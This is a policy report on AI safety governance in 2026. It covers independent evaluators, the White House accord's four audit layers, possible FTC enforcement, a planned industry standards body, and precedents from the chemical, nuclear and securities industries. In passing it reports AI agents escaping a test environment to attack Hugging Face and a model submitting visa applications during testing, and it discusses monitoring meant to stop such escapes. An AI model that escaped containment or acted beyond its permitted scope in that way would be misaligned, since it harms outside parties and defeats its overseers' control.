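The effect on other staff does not depend on who is right about the firings. In a letter of 8 October, the three former employees warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak openly, and urged OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni feared that the company would use the case as an excuse to break with METR. OpenAI replied that it agreed with the letter's recommendations and remained committed to using outside evaluators. The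 monitoring results that METR announced two weeks later suggest that its relationship with OpenAI survived, at least in part.

### Conditions for independent testing

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argue that auditors should be able not only to send a model questions but also to examine its inner workings and learn how the developer trained and tested it. METR's experience supports this, since its most important criticisms of Anthropic came from internal documents and data. The kind of API access that OpenAI and Anthropic discussed would not have revealed weak monitoring inside either company. Evaluators also need this deeper access before release if their results are to affect a launch.

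Evaluators also need a publication right that the company cannot override. Some redaction is unavoidable, but the evaluator should be free to disclose that the company removed something and whether it mattered. METR had that freedom in November, and without it readers might have mistaken a heavily cut report for a complete one. Letting an independent third party inspect the redactions and judge whether they were justified would offer stronger protection.

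The OpenAI dispute suggests that companies and evaluators should agree in writing on what employees may share, through which channels, and who decides in doubtful cases. Clear rules would protect companies' secrets, and they would also protect employees, because a company could not easily punish someone for a conversation the rules allowed.

Researchers without an agreement may break a company's terms of use simply by trying to jailbreak its model, and could lose their accounts or face legal action. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue or suspend people who test models in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly. This would allow research by people no company had chosen, whereas every arrangement described above depends on the company's consent. The White House accord of September 2026 also calls for an auditor,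 and some laws will require audits. A safe harbour for outside testers would not protect employees who answer their questions, so companies would need separate safeguards against retaliation.

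## The 2026 White House accord and the planned industry standards body

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of six companies signed a one-page White House accord in which each company promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The companies were Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which a later White House statement lists as SpaceX. Before the accord, developers had mostly arranged private evaluations one at a time.

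The accord's full title is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. On the day of the signing, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the title does not limit the accord to future superhuman systems. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already planning their own standards body, which could eventually tell auditors what to check.

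### The four layers of the accord

The White House posted the text on social media, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes it at length. Each company agrees to four "layers of controls and audits":

1. It will run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
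2. It will empower an internal team to check that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. It will work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who also assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. It will designate an independent committee of its board of directors to oversee this work, receive reports from the internal and external reviewers, and make sure the company acts on them.

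Suppose a company relies on monitoring software to stop AI agents from leaving a test environment. The internal team could stage escapes to see whether the software catches them. The auditor would examine the software separately and might find a kind of escape the team had not tried. Both would report to the board committee, which could ask the chief executive why a known gap had not been fixed. Safety staff would have a formal route to the directors, which is useful if managers are in a hurry to launch.

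The controls apply during training, so they cover models that only a company's own staff can use. They would cover tests like the one that OpenAI's agents escaped in July to attack Hugging Face.

However, the auditor has to check only whether controls are "operating as intended", not whether they are good enough. A company could pass by showing that weak monitoring software works as designed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no single testing method and creates no common, government-appointed auditor. Two companies could therefore both report a successful audit after very different examinations.

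None of the four layers requires a company to publish anything or specifies when a model is too dangerous to release. The 2023 White House commitments called for public reports, and in Seoul companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks enough. The accord is more specific than either earlier agreement about who inside a company is responsible for safety, but it gives the public less information.

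Later standards could fill some of these gaps. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, although these meetings carry antitrust risks. They also accepted that turning the four layers into law might make sense. But Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the text supports this only "over time" and does not call for immediate legislation.

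### Who did not sign

Many more executives attended the White House meeting than signed the accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir among those who did not sign.

Microsoft and Amazon are the most significant absentees. Both belong to the Frontier Model Forum and signed the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul commitments. The absence of AMD and Palantir matters less, because neither is known mainly for training frontier models.

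The accord states that "every company" training and deploying frontier models should have robust controls, but only the signatories have promised to adopt them. Crowell & Moring notes that few companies train such models, while many more deploy them. A bank that builds a customer service agent on another company's model could cause harm through its own mistakes, and an audit of the model's developer might not find those mistakes.

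### The dates set in December

The accord had no deadlines. On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, is one of three vice chairs. The group has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so the report is due around the start of February 2027.

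*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force soon told AI companies to disclose any rogue behaviour by their products and fix it immediately. The disclosure requirement was new, since the accord's four layers require companies to fix problems but not to report them to the government. The directive followed an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model in testing had submitted visa applications.

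On 3 December, members of the task force met the six signatories and agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the timetable from the White House statement.

| By the end of | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over model safety, engage an outside auditor, and announce a dated plan for technical safety controls |
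| January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance with the accord |

According to CNA (2026), the companies "committed" to having minimum standards in place but only "will aim" to have the board committee meet, so a company whose committee had not met by February could say that it had tried. The timetable sets no date for the auditors to finish their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract, and the first audit might take months or years.

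The order of the dates is also awkward, because companies will hire auditors a month before they need minimum standards. An auditor may therefore start with little to measure a company against. A good auditor could use that month to point out weaknesses in the draft standards, but it would later have to audit controls it had helped design. The board committees may also have to review compliance with standards that are only days old.

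Neither CNA's nor Stan's report of the December meeting names an auditor for any of the six companies. Anthropic's most obvious candidate is METR, which already evaluates Anthropic's risks from inside the company. The accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" could cover that work, but the December statement refers to an auditor that each company will "hire", and METR takes no payment for its evaluations. The other companies could choose an accounting firm, a security company or a specialist in AI testing. Until they announce their choices, outsiders cannot judge whether the auditors are qualified or independent.

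### Whether the FTC could enforce the accord

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The accord has no penalty for a company that breaks its promises. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no enforcement mechanism. When Trump listed agencies that could deal with bad actors, he included the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC.

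The FTC may still be the agency best placed to act. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices, and Zweifel-Keegan argues in *A view from DC* that the agency can use its powers to enforce commitments like those in the accord. A company that publicly promises an audit and then skips it may have deceived its customers, even though no law required the audit.

Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) gives the agency's test for deception, which has three parts. In a case about the accord, the FTC would have to prove each of them:

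- *The company made a misleading claim, left something out or acted in a misleading way.* The accord is useful evidence because the signatories state that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. The FTC could easily show that a company had hired no auditor. It would have much more trouble proving that a company's controls were not "robust".
- *The claim was likely to mislead consumers who were acting reasonably.* The FTC's view of deception is broad. According to The National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026), it includes implied claims, half-truths and cases where only a "significant minority" of consumers are misled. A company that hired an auditor but refused it any useful access might therefore still be at risk.
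- *The claim was material, meaning that it mattered to the consumer's decision.* This may be the hardest part, since few people choose a chatbot because of its maker's board committees. But the accord itself links safe development to the trust of customers. Mark Zuckerberg also wrote that the controls and audits "should give people more confidence" in the technology. The FTC's case would be stronger if a company had used the accord to sell its models to hospitals or banks.

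The December timetable helps the FTC because it turned general promises into actions with dates. A company can still limit its risk by publicly leaving the accord before it breaks a promise, because new customers could hardly claim to have relied on a commitment it had already withdrawn.

### How likely an FTC case is

The FTC is investigating two of the signatories. It confirmed the investigation on 30 September, the day after the signing, but Keith (2026) notes in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the agency did not say whether it had found any violation. Zweifel-Keegan writes that METR is also under investigation.

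Two weeks later the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, as CBS News confirmed in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC wants records of safety incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials, which would help it compare what the companies told customers with what they did. The same article cites as precedent the FTC's actions against companies that failed to take reasonable measures to protect consumers' data.

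Ferguson's record is mixed. In 2024, as a commissioner, Ferguson dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that the agency was stretching its authority by punishing a developer for what other people might do with a general-purpose tool. The FTC cancelled the order in 2025, when Ferguson was chairman.

That objection has less force against a broken safety promise, because the case would concern the company's own statements. In September 2026, Ferguson also argued that developers should not escape liability by treating an AI agent, rather than the company, as responsible. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* describes a "dual approach" under Trump, in which the FTC has cut back on cases about what AI products can do but still pursues companies for false claims about them. A deception case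 over the accord would fit that policy.

Ferguson's two jobs complicate enforcement. As a vice chair of the task force, Ferguson attended the meeting that set the December dates, and as FTC chairman, Ferguson would help decide whether to sue a company for missing them. The FTC might act quickly because its chairman knows exactly what the companies agreed to, but it might also be reluctant to admit that the administration's main safety policy had failed. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes the task force as apparently more interested in American leadership than in regulation.

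A case based only on the accord therefore looks unlikely in the near future. The FTC will probably find it easier to build a case around an incident that harmed someone and cite the accord as further evidence of what the company had promised. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws in October, and a state could try a similar claim over a broken safety promise without waiting for the FTC.

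### Support and criticism

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gave the accord a qualified welcome. It likes that each company can choose an auditor and that the auditor needs no government licence, and it sees the FTC as a way to punish companies that break their commitments. It also argues that audits could help courts after an accident, because an auditor's records might show whether a company had been reckless or had missed a danger that nobody in the industry knew about.

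Cato's main criticism is that the accord lists duties for companies but sets no limits on what officials may do to a company that falls short. Cato asks who decides whether controls are robust, whether a good audit protects a company from legal action, and whether the government could respond with export controls, as it did against Anthropic in June. It warns that the administration could punish companies with little justification. Clear penalties could protect the signatories as well as the public, since companies would know the maximum penalty for a breach.

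Cato also worries about companies that had no part in writing the accord. A new developer could ignore it, at least until a court decided that the accord's terms had become standard practice for the industry. Smaller companies might then have to follow those terms.

Other critics consider self-regulation the wrong approach altogether. Lina Khan, the FTC's chair under Biden, told ABC News that "self-regulation efforts by big tech have been a proven failure" and called on Congress to act (*Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, wants legal liability, regulation and changes to the race between developers. Pascal argues that this race drives developers to make unsafe decisions while the public bears the consequences. An auditor can tell a board that a control is weak, but the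 directors still face competitive pressure when they decide whether to delay a product.

Liability would change that decision by making the company pay for more of the damage it causes. But liability works best when victims can identify the cause and the company can afford to compensate them, and either condition could fail in a catastrophe. This is a good reason to combine liability with checks before release, which is close to what Pascal proposes.

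Congress is unlikely to settle the matter soon. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological progress had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete and called consensus "elusive". Crowell & Moring note that a bill called the FRONTIER Act contains many of the accord's ideas, including risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation. Zuckerberg described the accord as "a start", but it sets no date for the companies or the government to decide whether a law is needed.

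### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want a new industry body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to help decide what a competent audit includes. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed the underlying idea in July 2026, an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. Industry would provide most of its funding, because testing on that scale needs expensive computing power and highly paid staff.

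On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a body with federal oversight, and the White House drafted an executive order to create one. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the original reporting, attributes the failure to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within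 the industry before the government went further.

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported on 24 September that the companies were going ahead without government oversight. Five days later Zuckerberg and Huang signed the White House accord, which calls for audits and regular meetings on standards but creates no regulator. The two men may have found it easier to accept because it leaves each company in charge of its own controls.

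According to 李, the authority would have four main tasks:

- supporting tests of models by third parties before release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- working out how companies should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made
- certifying independent auditors.

The third task could be useful because companies have promised in Seoul and elsewhere to test models or involve outsiders "as appropriate", and a common rule could replace that phrase with a minimum number of days or a required level of access. Certification could also stop a company from satisfying the accord with an unqualified auditor. But the audited companies would be paying the body that certifies their auditors, so the body would need protection from its funders.

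The working group has discussed Beth Barnes, METR's founder, as a possible scientific adviser, along with Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. Both know the subject well, but the field is small and each has a potential conflict of interest, since METR might apply for the authority's certification and OpenAI would be subject to its standards. People discussed for other senior posts include Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, Biden's former science adviser. The group had not yet approached some of the candidates.

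The working group has not decided whether the authority should test models itself. Some members think CAISI has too few resources for the increasingly complicated tests that frontier models need, and want the authority to supplement CAISI's work. Testing by both bodies could produce better results than testing by either alone, but it could also give a developer two sets of findings and a reason to emphasise the more favourable one.

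Membership is also unsettled. The authority would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not expected to face evaluation at first, but they could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. The companies have not explained how the authority would enforce its decisions. Without legal powers, it could probably publish a failed evaluation, refuse a certificate or expel a member, but it could not stop a release.

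Competitors are suspicious of the plan. Two days before OpenAI's confirmation, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to the choice of "who writes them". Cohere would benefit from weaker rules, but Ferguson raised much the same concern in the remark about "moat-digging".

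Once people download an open-weight model, its developer cannot monitor how they use it or recall it if someone finds a flaw. A standard written by companies that sell access through their own servers might require both monitoring and recall. Exempting open-weight models would leave a large gap, however, because letting anyone download a model with dangerous abilities does not make it safer. A fair standard would probably rely more on testing before release, which any developer can do, and open-weight developers would need a say in how those tests worked.

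The Information reported only that the authority's backers hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but some news aggregators have described it as already running. On 8 October, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) still said that Clayton "may permit" industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation. Even if the authority opens on schedule, the accord's signatories will have to choose their auditors before it has had time to certify any.

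## Earlier industry self-regulation in chemicals, nuclear power and securities

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would copy the body that polices American stockbrokers. The nuclear and chemical industries also set up bodies to police themselves, each after a serious accident. All three have run for decades, and they differ in what happens to a member that breaks the rules.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

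In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched the Responsible Care programme in 1989 and made participation a condition of membership.

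The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices. They specified which procedures companies should have, but not how much pollution to cut. A company could satisfy the rule on continually reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

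*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the chemical industry's self-regulation program, Responsible Care, worked without sanctions. American law requires factories to report their toxic chemical emissions each year, and King and Lenox used these reports for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 were members of Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 were members by 1996. To compare members with non-members fairly, King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity and calculated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit.

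The industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half, so a member could truthfully have advertised great progress even though members improved more slowly than other firms. After the programme began, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about two. When King and Lenox compared individual plants instead of whole firms, members did somewhat better but still lagged well behind non-members.

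Companies chose whether to join, so members may already have differed from other firms. King and Lenox dealt with this partly by comparing each firm with itself over time, which removes the effect of any lasting differences between firms. Membership still appeared to slow improvement, but the effect was no longer statistically significant. This estimate depends entirely on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the programme failed to help than that it did harm.

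### Adverse selection and free riding

King and Lenox also found that firms with unusually dirty plants were more likely to join. This is adverse selection, in which a programme attracts the least desirable members because it cannot screen or expel them. A heavy polluter gains more than a clean firm from membership that makes them look alike, and after an accident it can cite that membership as evidence that it was not negligent. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may only have appeared dirtier because they reported their emissions more fully.

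Responsible Care also suffered from free riding. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, describes how some companies stayed outside Responsible Care and still gained from any improvement in the industry's reputation. These companies tended to be small or to make few chemicals. Others joined for the legitimacy but made little effort. A trade association has few ways to stop either group, because it cannot force firms to join, members can leave to avoid punishment, and fines may breach antitrust law.

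In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for a better way to separate the programme's effect from differences between the firms that joined and those that did not. A firm joins with all its plants at once, so if Dow Chemical joined because of local pressure over a plant in New Jersey, its Louisiana plant would become a member for reasons unrelated to its own pollution. They could then compare the Louisiana plant with similar plants outside the programme. The method assumes that cleaner technology at one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up another, which may not always be true.

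An early version of their study, covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, found no reduction in pollution per employee, and several of its calculations showed toxic air pollution per employee rising by 7–9% relative to similar plants. The final version, published in 2013 and based on 3,278 plants, estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Average pollution was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of average progress. The figures changed enough between versions that the size of the increase is uncertain, but neither version found an average benefit. Membership may have increased pollution by reducing the pressure from regulators and campaigners that had kept firms careful.

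The same researchers reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69% reduction. A second method, matching members with similar non-members, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The programme may have worked better against accidents because an explosion is visible and immediately costs the plant's owner money, whereas few people notice routine emissions.

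Responsible Care also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical firm did less harm to the others after the programme began. This protection was one of the programme's purposes, but it may also have weakened members' reason to watch one another.

### What outside certification added

Critics had long complained that members assessed their own performance. In 2002 the association announced that outside auditors would have to certify every member. Certification became mandatory in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits.

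Two studies compared members and non-members before and after the change. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents.

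One plausible reason is that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, not whether its emissions were low. Another is that government rules had come to cover most of what Responsible Care originally did, which left certification less to improve. These rules covered 13% of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002, according to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in an earlier draft titled *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*.

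The American Chemistry Council presents a better record in *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers 2026* (2026), which reports more than 2,000 outside audits since 2004 and a 24% fall in the most serious category of process accidents since 2017. But the report does not compare members with other firms, and King and Lenox's results show that a falling total can be misleading without that comparison.

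### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) recounts that a panel set up by President Carter recommended creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Utilities pay for it, and its board consists mainly of their chief executives. No law requires a utility to join, but every American utility with a nuclear plant has.

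INPO's teams, which include experienced staff from other utilities, visit each plant to watch people work and look for weaknesses. INPO then grades the plant and shares the grade with the chief executives of the other utilities but not with the public, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know its grade. Ho Nieh, chair of the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calls the process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" in Camacho (2026), *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*.

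Nuclear operators that fall short of INPO's standards risk more than embarrassment. Insurers refer to those standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. INPO can also turn to the NRC, which can close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a member, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

Utilities also have a financial interest in one another's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, all reactor operators must contribute if an accident anywhere in the country costs more than the owner's private insurance covers. The commentator Reddy argues that this gives each operator a strong incentive to monitor the others.

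According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the industrial accident rate and workers' collective radiation dose at American nuclear plants are each a seventh of what they were in the 1980s. Most plants now go a whole year without an automatic emergency shutdown. Camacho also cites a 1998 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that credited INPO's work with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power.

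It is much harder to establish how much of the improvement was due to INPO. Every utility joined at about the same time, so there are no non-members to compare, a problem Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note for industries of this kind. The federal regulator and the utilities' own management were changing too, and *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's trade group, NEI, lists both alongside INPO among the causes of improvement. Utilities might have made some of the same changes without INPO, because safety saves them money. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

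Devanney, another commentator, criticises INPO as a bureaucratic monopoly controlled by the big utilities, with little reason to welcome new competitors. INPO may also be losing its universal membership. In April 2026 only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined its scheme for reactor suppliers. Of the others, Oklo hoped to join, while an adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit fully. In July the reactor developer TerraPower became the first advanced nuclear company to join the institute itself, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026).

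### FINRA and the securities industry

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that most American brokerage firms must join. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) explains how it combines industry expertise with public power. FINRA writes rules, which take effect only if the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves them. It also examines its members and punishes violations. A firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules itself.

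FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a member, and a brokerage that loses its membership generally has to stop dealing with the public. In 2021 FINRA ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million in fines and compensation, its largest penalty at the time. It is hard to test whether such sanctions make brokers more honest because, as with INPO, compulsory or universal membership leaves researchers without a comparison group.

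Critics disagree about whether FINRA is too close to the industry or too much like a government. Twelve of its governors represent the public and ten represent the industry, but FINRA (2026) identifies its chairman, Scott Curtis, as the chief operating officer of Raymond James Financial, a brokerage group. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) cites an earlier article in the same paper that attacked bodies like FINRA as an "administrative state inside the administrative state", with powers that belong to government but little accountability.

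This second criticism has a constitutional side. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, points out that FINRA has the equivalent of its own judges. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision. American courts are likely to require more government supervision of private regulators that have more power over their members.

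### Sanctions, oversight and shared exposure

| | Responsible Care | INPO | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Required only of the trade association's members | Voluntary, but every nuclear utility belongs | Compulsory for most brokers |
| Sanctions | Expulsion, which the association had never used when researchers studied it | Bad grades before peers, effects on insurance, referral to the NRC | Fines, suspension and expulsion |
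| Outside oversight | None at first, private auditors from 2005 | The NRC, which inspects plants itself | The SEC, which approves rules and hears appeals |
| Exposure to another member's failure | Shared reputation | Shared reputation and shared accident costs | Weaker, since customers can move to another broker |

INPO's example suggests that a self-regulator does not need to fine its members if someone else can impose a serious penalty. King and Lenox quote the political scientist Joseph Rees, who called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They conclude that sanctions probably have to come from informed outsiders, because members may go easy on one another or use penalties against competitors. King later made a similar point in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, which also lists impartial checks and a forum for revising the rules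 as features of successful programmes.

After Bhopal, every chemical company knew that a rival's accident could hurt it. This shared risk was not enough to make self-regulation work, because each company could still save money by polluting as long as outsiders did not notice. Responsible Care's auditors did not solve this, perhaps because they had no authority over results and no regulator backed their findings.

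### Which of these conditions hold in AI

Several writers have applied these lessons to AI. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) studies aviation and nuclear power and argues that consortia such as the Frontier Model Forum can play an important part in safety because they draw on the companies' expertise. But it also makes recommendations to national regulators, and in nuclear power the consortium was effective largely because of the regulator.

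Only a few companies operate at the frontier of AI, an important advantage it shares with nuclear power. A small group can meet regularly, and each member can see who is not contributing. An early proposal in Lawfare for a supervised AI self-regulator noted that nearly every leading developer already belonged to the Forum, so part of the structure exists. Developers also share a reputation to some extent, since a catastrophe caused by one company's model would probably bring stricter rules for all of them.

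The clearest difference between nuclear power and AI is competition. Rees thought INPO benefited from regulation that limited competition between utilities, so one plant lost little by teaching another how to run better. AI companies compete for the same customers, and sharing a safety lesson may show rivals how a company built its model. RAND, a research institute that studied seven security compliance regimes across American industries, questions whether self-regulation is adequate for AI security given competitive pressure. Thomas sees an advantage in rivalry, because each developer would want the regulator to examine the others. That could help a body with the power to act on complaints, but a voluntary consortium can do little more than pass them on.

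AI companies also lack the financial ties that nuclear operators have to one another. No law makes Google pay for damage that OpenAI's models cause. A competitor's accident may bring a company new customers, unless it is so serious that the public turns against the whole industry. Reddy's argument about peer monitoring therefore applies to AI only if legislators or insurers create some form of shared liability.

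The government has powers over AI companies, and in June 2026 export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. But a regulator backing a consortium needs to act predictably and know the subject well. The NRC inspects reactors under published rules, whereas the federal framework for testing AI models is secret and CAISI has no authority to order changes.

Thomas argues that a FINRA for AI would need a law to make membership compulsory, give a government agency power over its rules and exempt its safety work from antitrust law. He also wants independent governors to outnumber industry governors, and a levy on providers of computing power so that no single developer could threaten the budget. The Cato Institute focuses more on FINRA's use of technical experts, and suggests that accredited evaluators could test models before release and audit companies afterwards. The planned Standards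 Authority would have some of this expertise, but at first it would be closer to Responsible Care than to FINRA, because its founders intend to start without government oversight and cannot compel other developers to join.

The September 2026 accord faces a similar risk because its auditors must check that a company's controls work as intended, but not that they are sufficient. Responsible Care's auditors also examined systems instead of results, and researchers found no benefit. AI auditors could avoid this by measuring outcomes, such as how often a monitor misses a dangerous action, and by using the same measure at every company. Outsiders would then need to see the figures. King and Lenox could test the chemical industry's promises only because the law required both members and non-members to publish their emissions.

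## The EU Code of Practice, a voluntary code backed by law

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, as with the Seoul commitments, and companies that sign the safety chapter promise to write a safety framework and test their models against it. But the code also explains how to comply with the EU AI Act. The Commission can fine companies that break the Act or order them to withdraw a model, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a reactor.

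### Duties under the AI Act

The Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to document the model for the authorities and for businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content used to train it, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning those advanced enough to cause large-scale harm. Providers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing (red teaming), and reduce the risks they find. They must also secure the models against attack and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations).

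These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while models already on the market have until August 2027. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes this delay as a grace period for companies to work with the AI Office. The maximum fine is now €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so one with €20 billion could owe up to €600 million.

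The EU has since amended the Act through a package called the AI Omnibus. The package postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not delay enforcement of the duties for general-purpose models.

### Who signed and why

Companies that sign the code can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories will have less administrative work and more legal certainty. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties but must prove compliance another way. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Meta refused to sign, so the US government exaggerated when it accused the Commission of forcing American companies to do so. Still,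 companies plainly had more to gain from signing this code than a pledge with no law behind it.

About 26 companies signed at the start, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but no Chinese developer. Many of the others are small firms not covered by the safety and security chapter. The independent experts who led its drafting assumed that only five to 15 companies would have to meet the systemic-risk duties.

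Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. In a statement quoted in The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, the company said it "supports AI safety". It considered the copyright rules an overreach and other parts of the code harmful to innovation.

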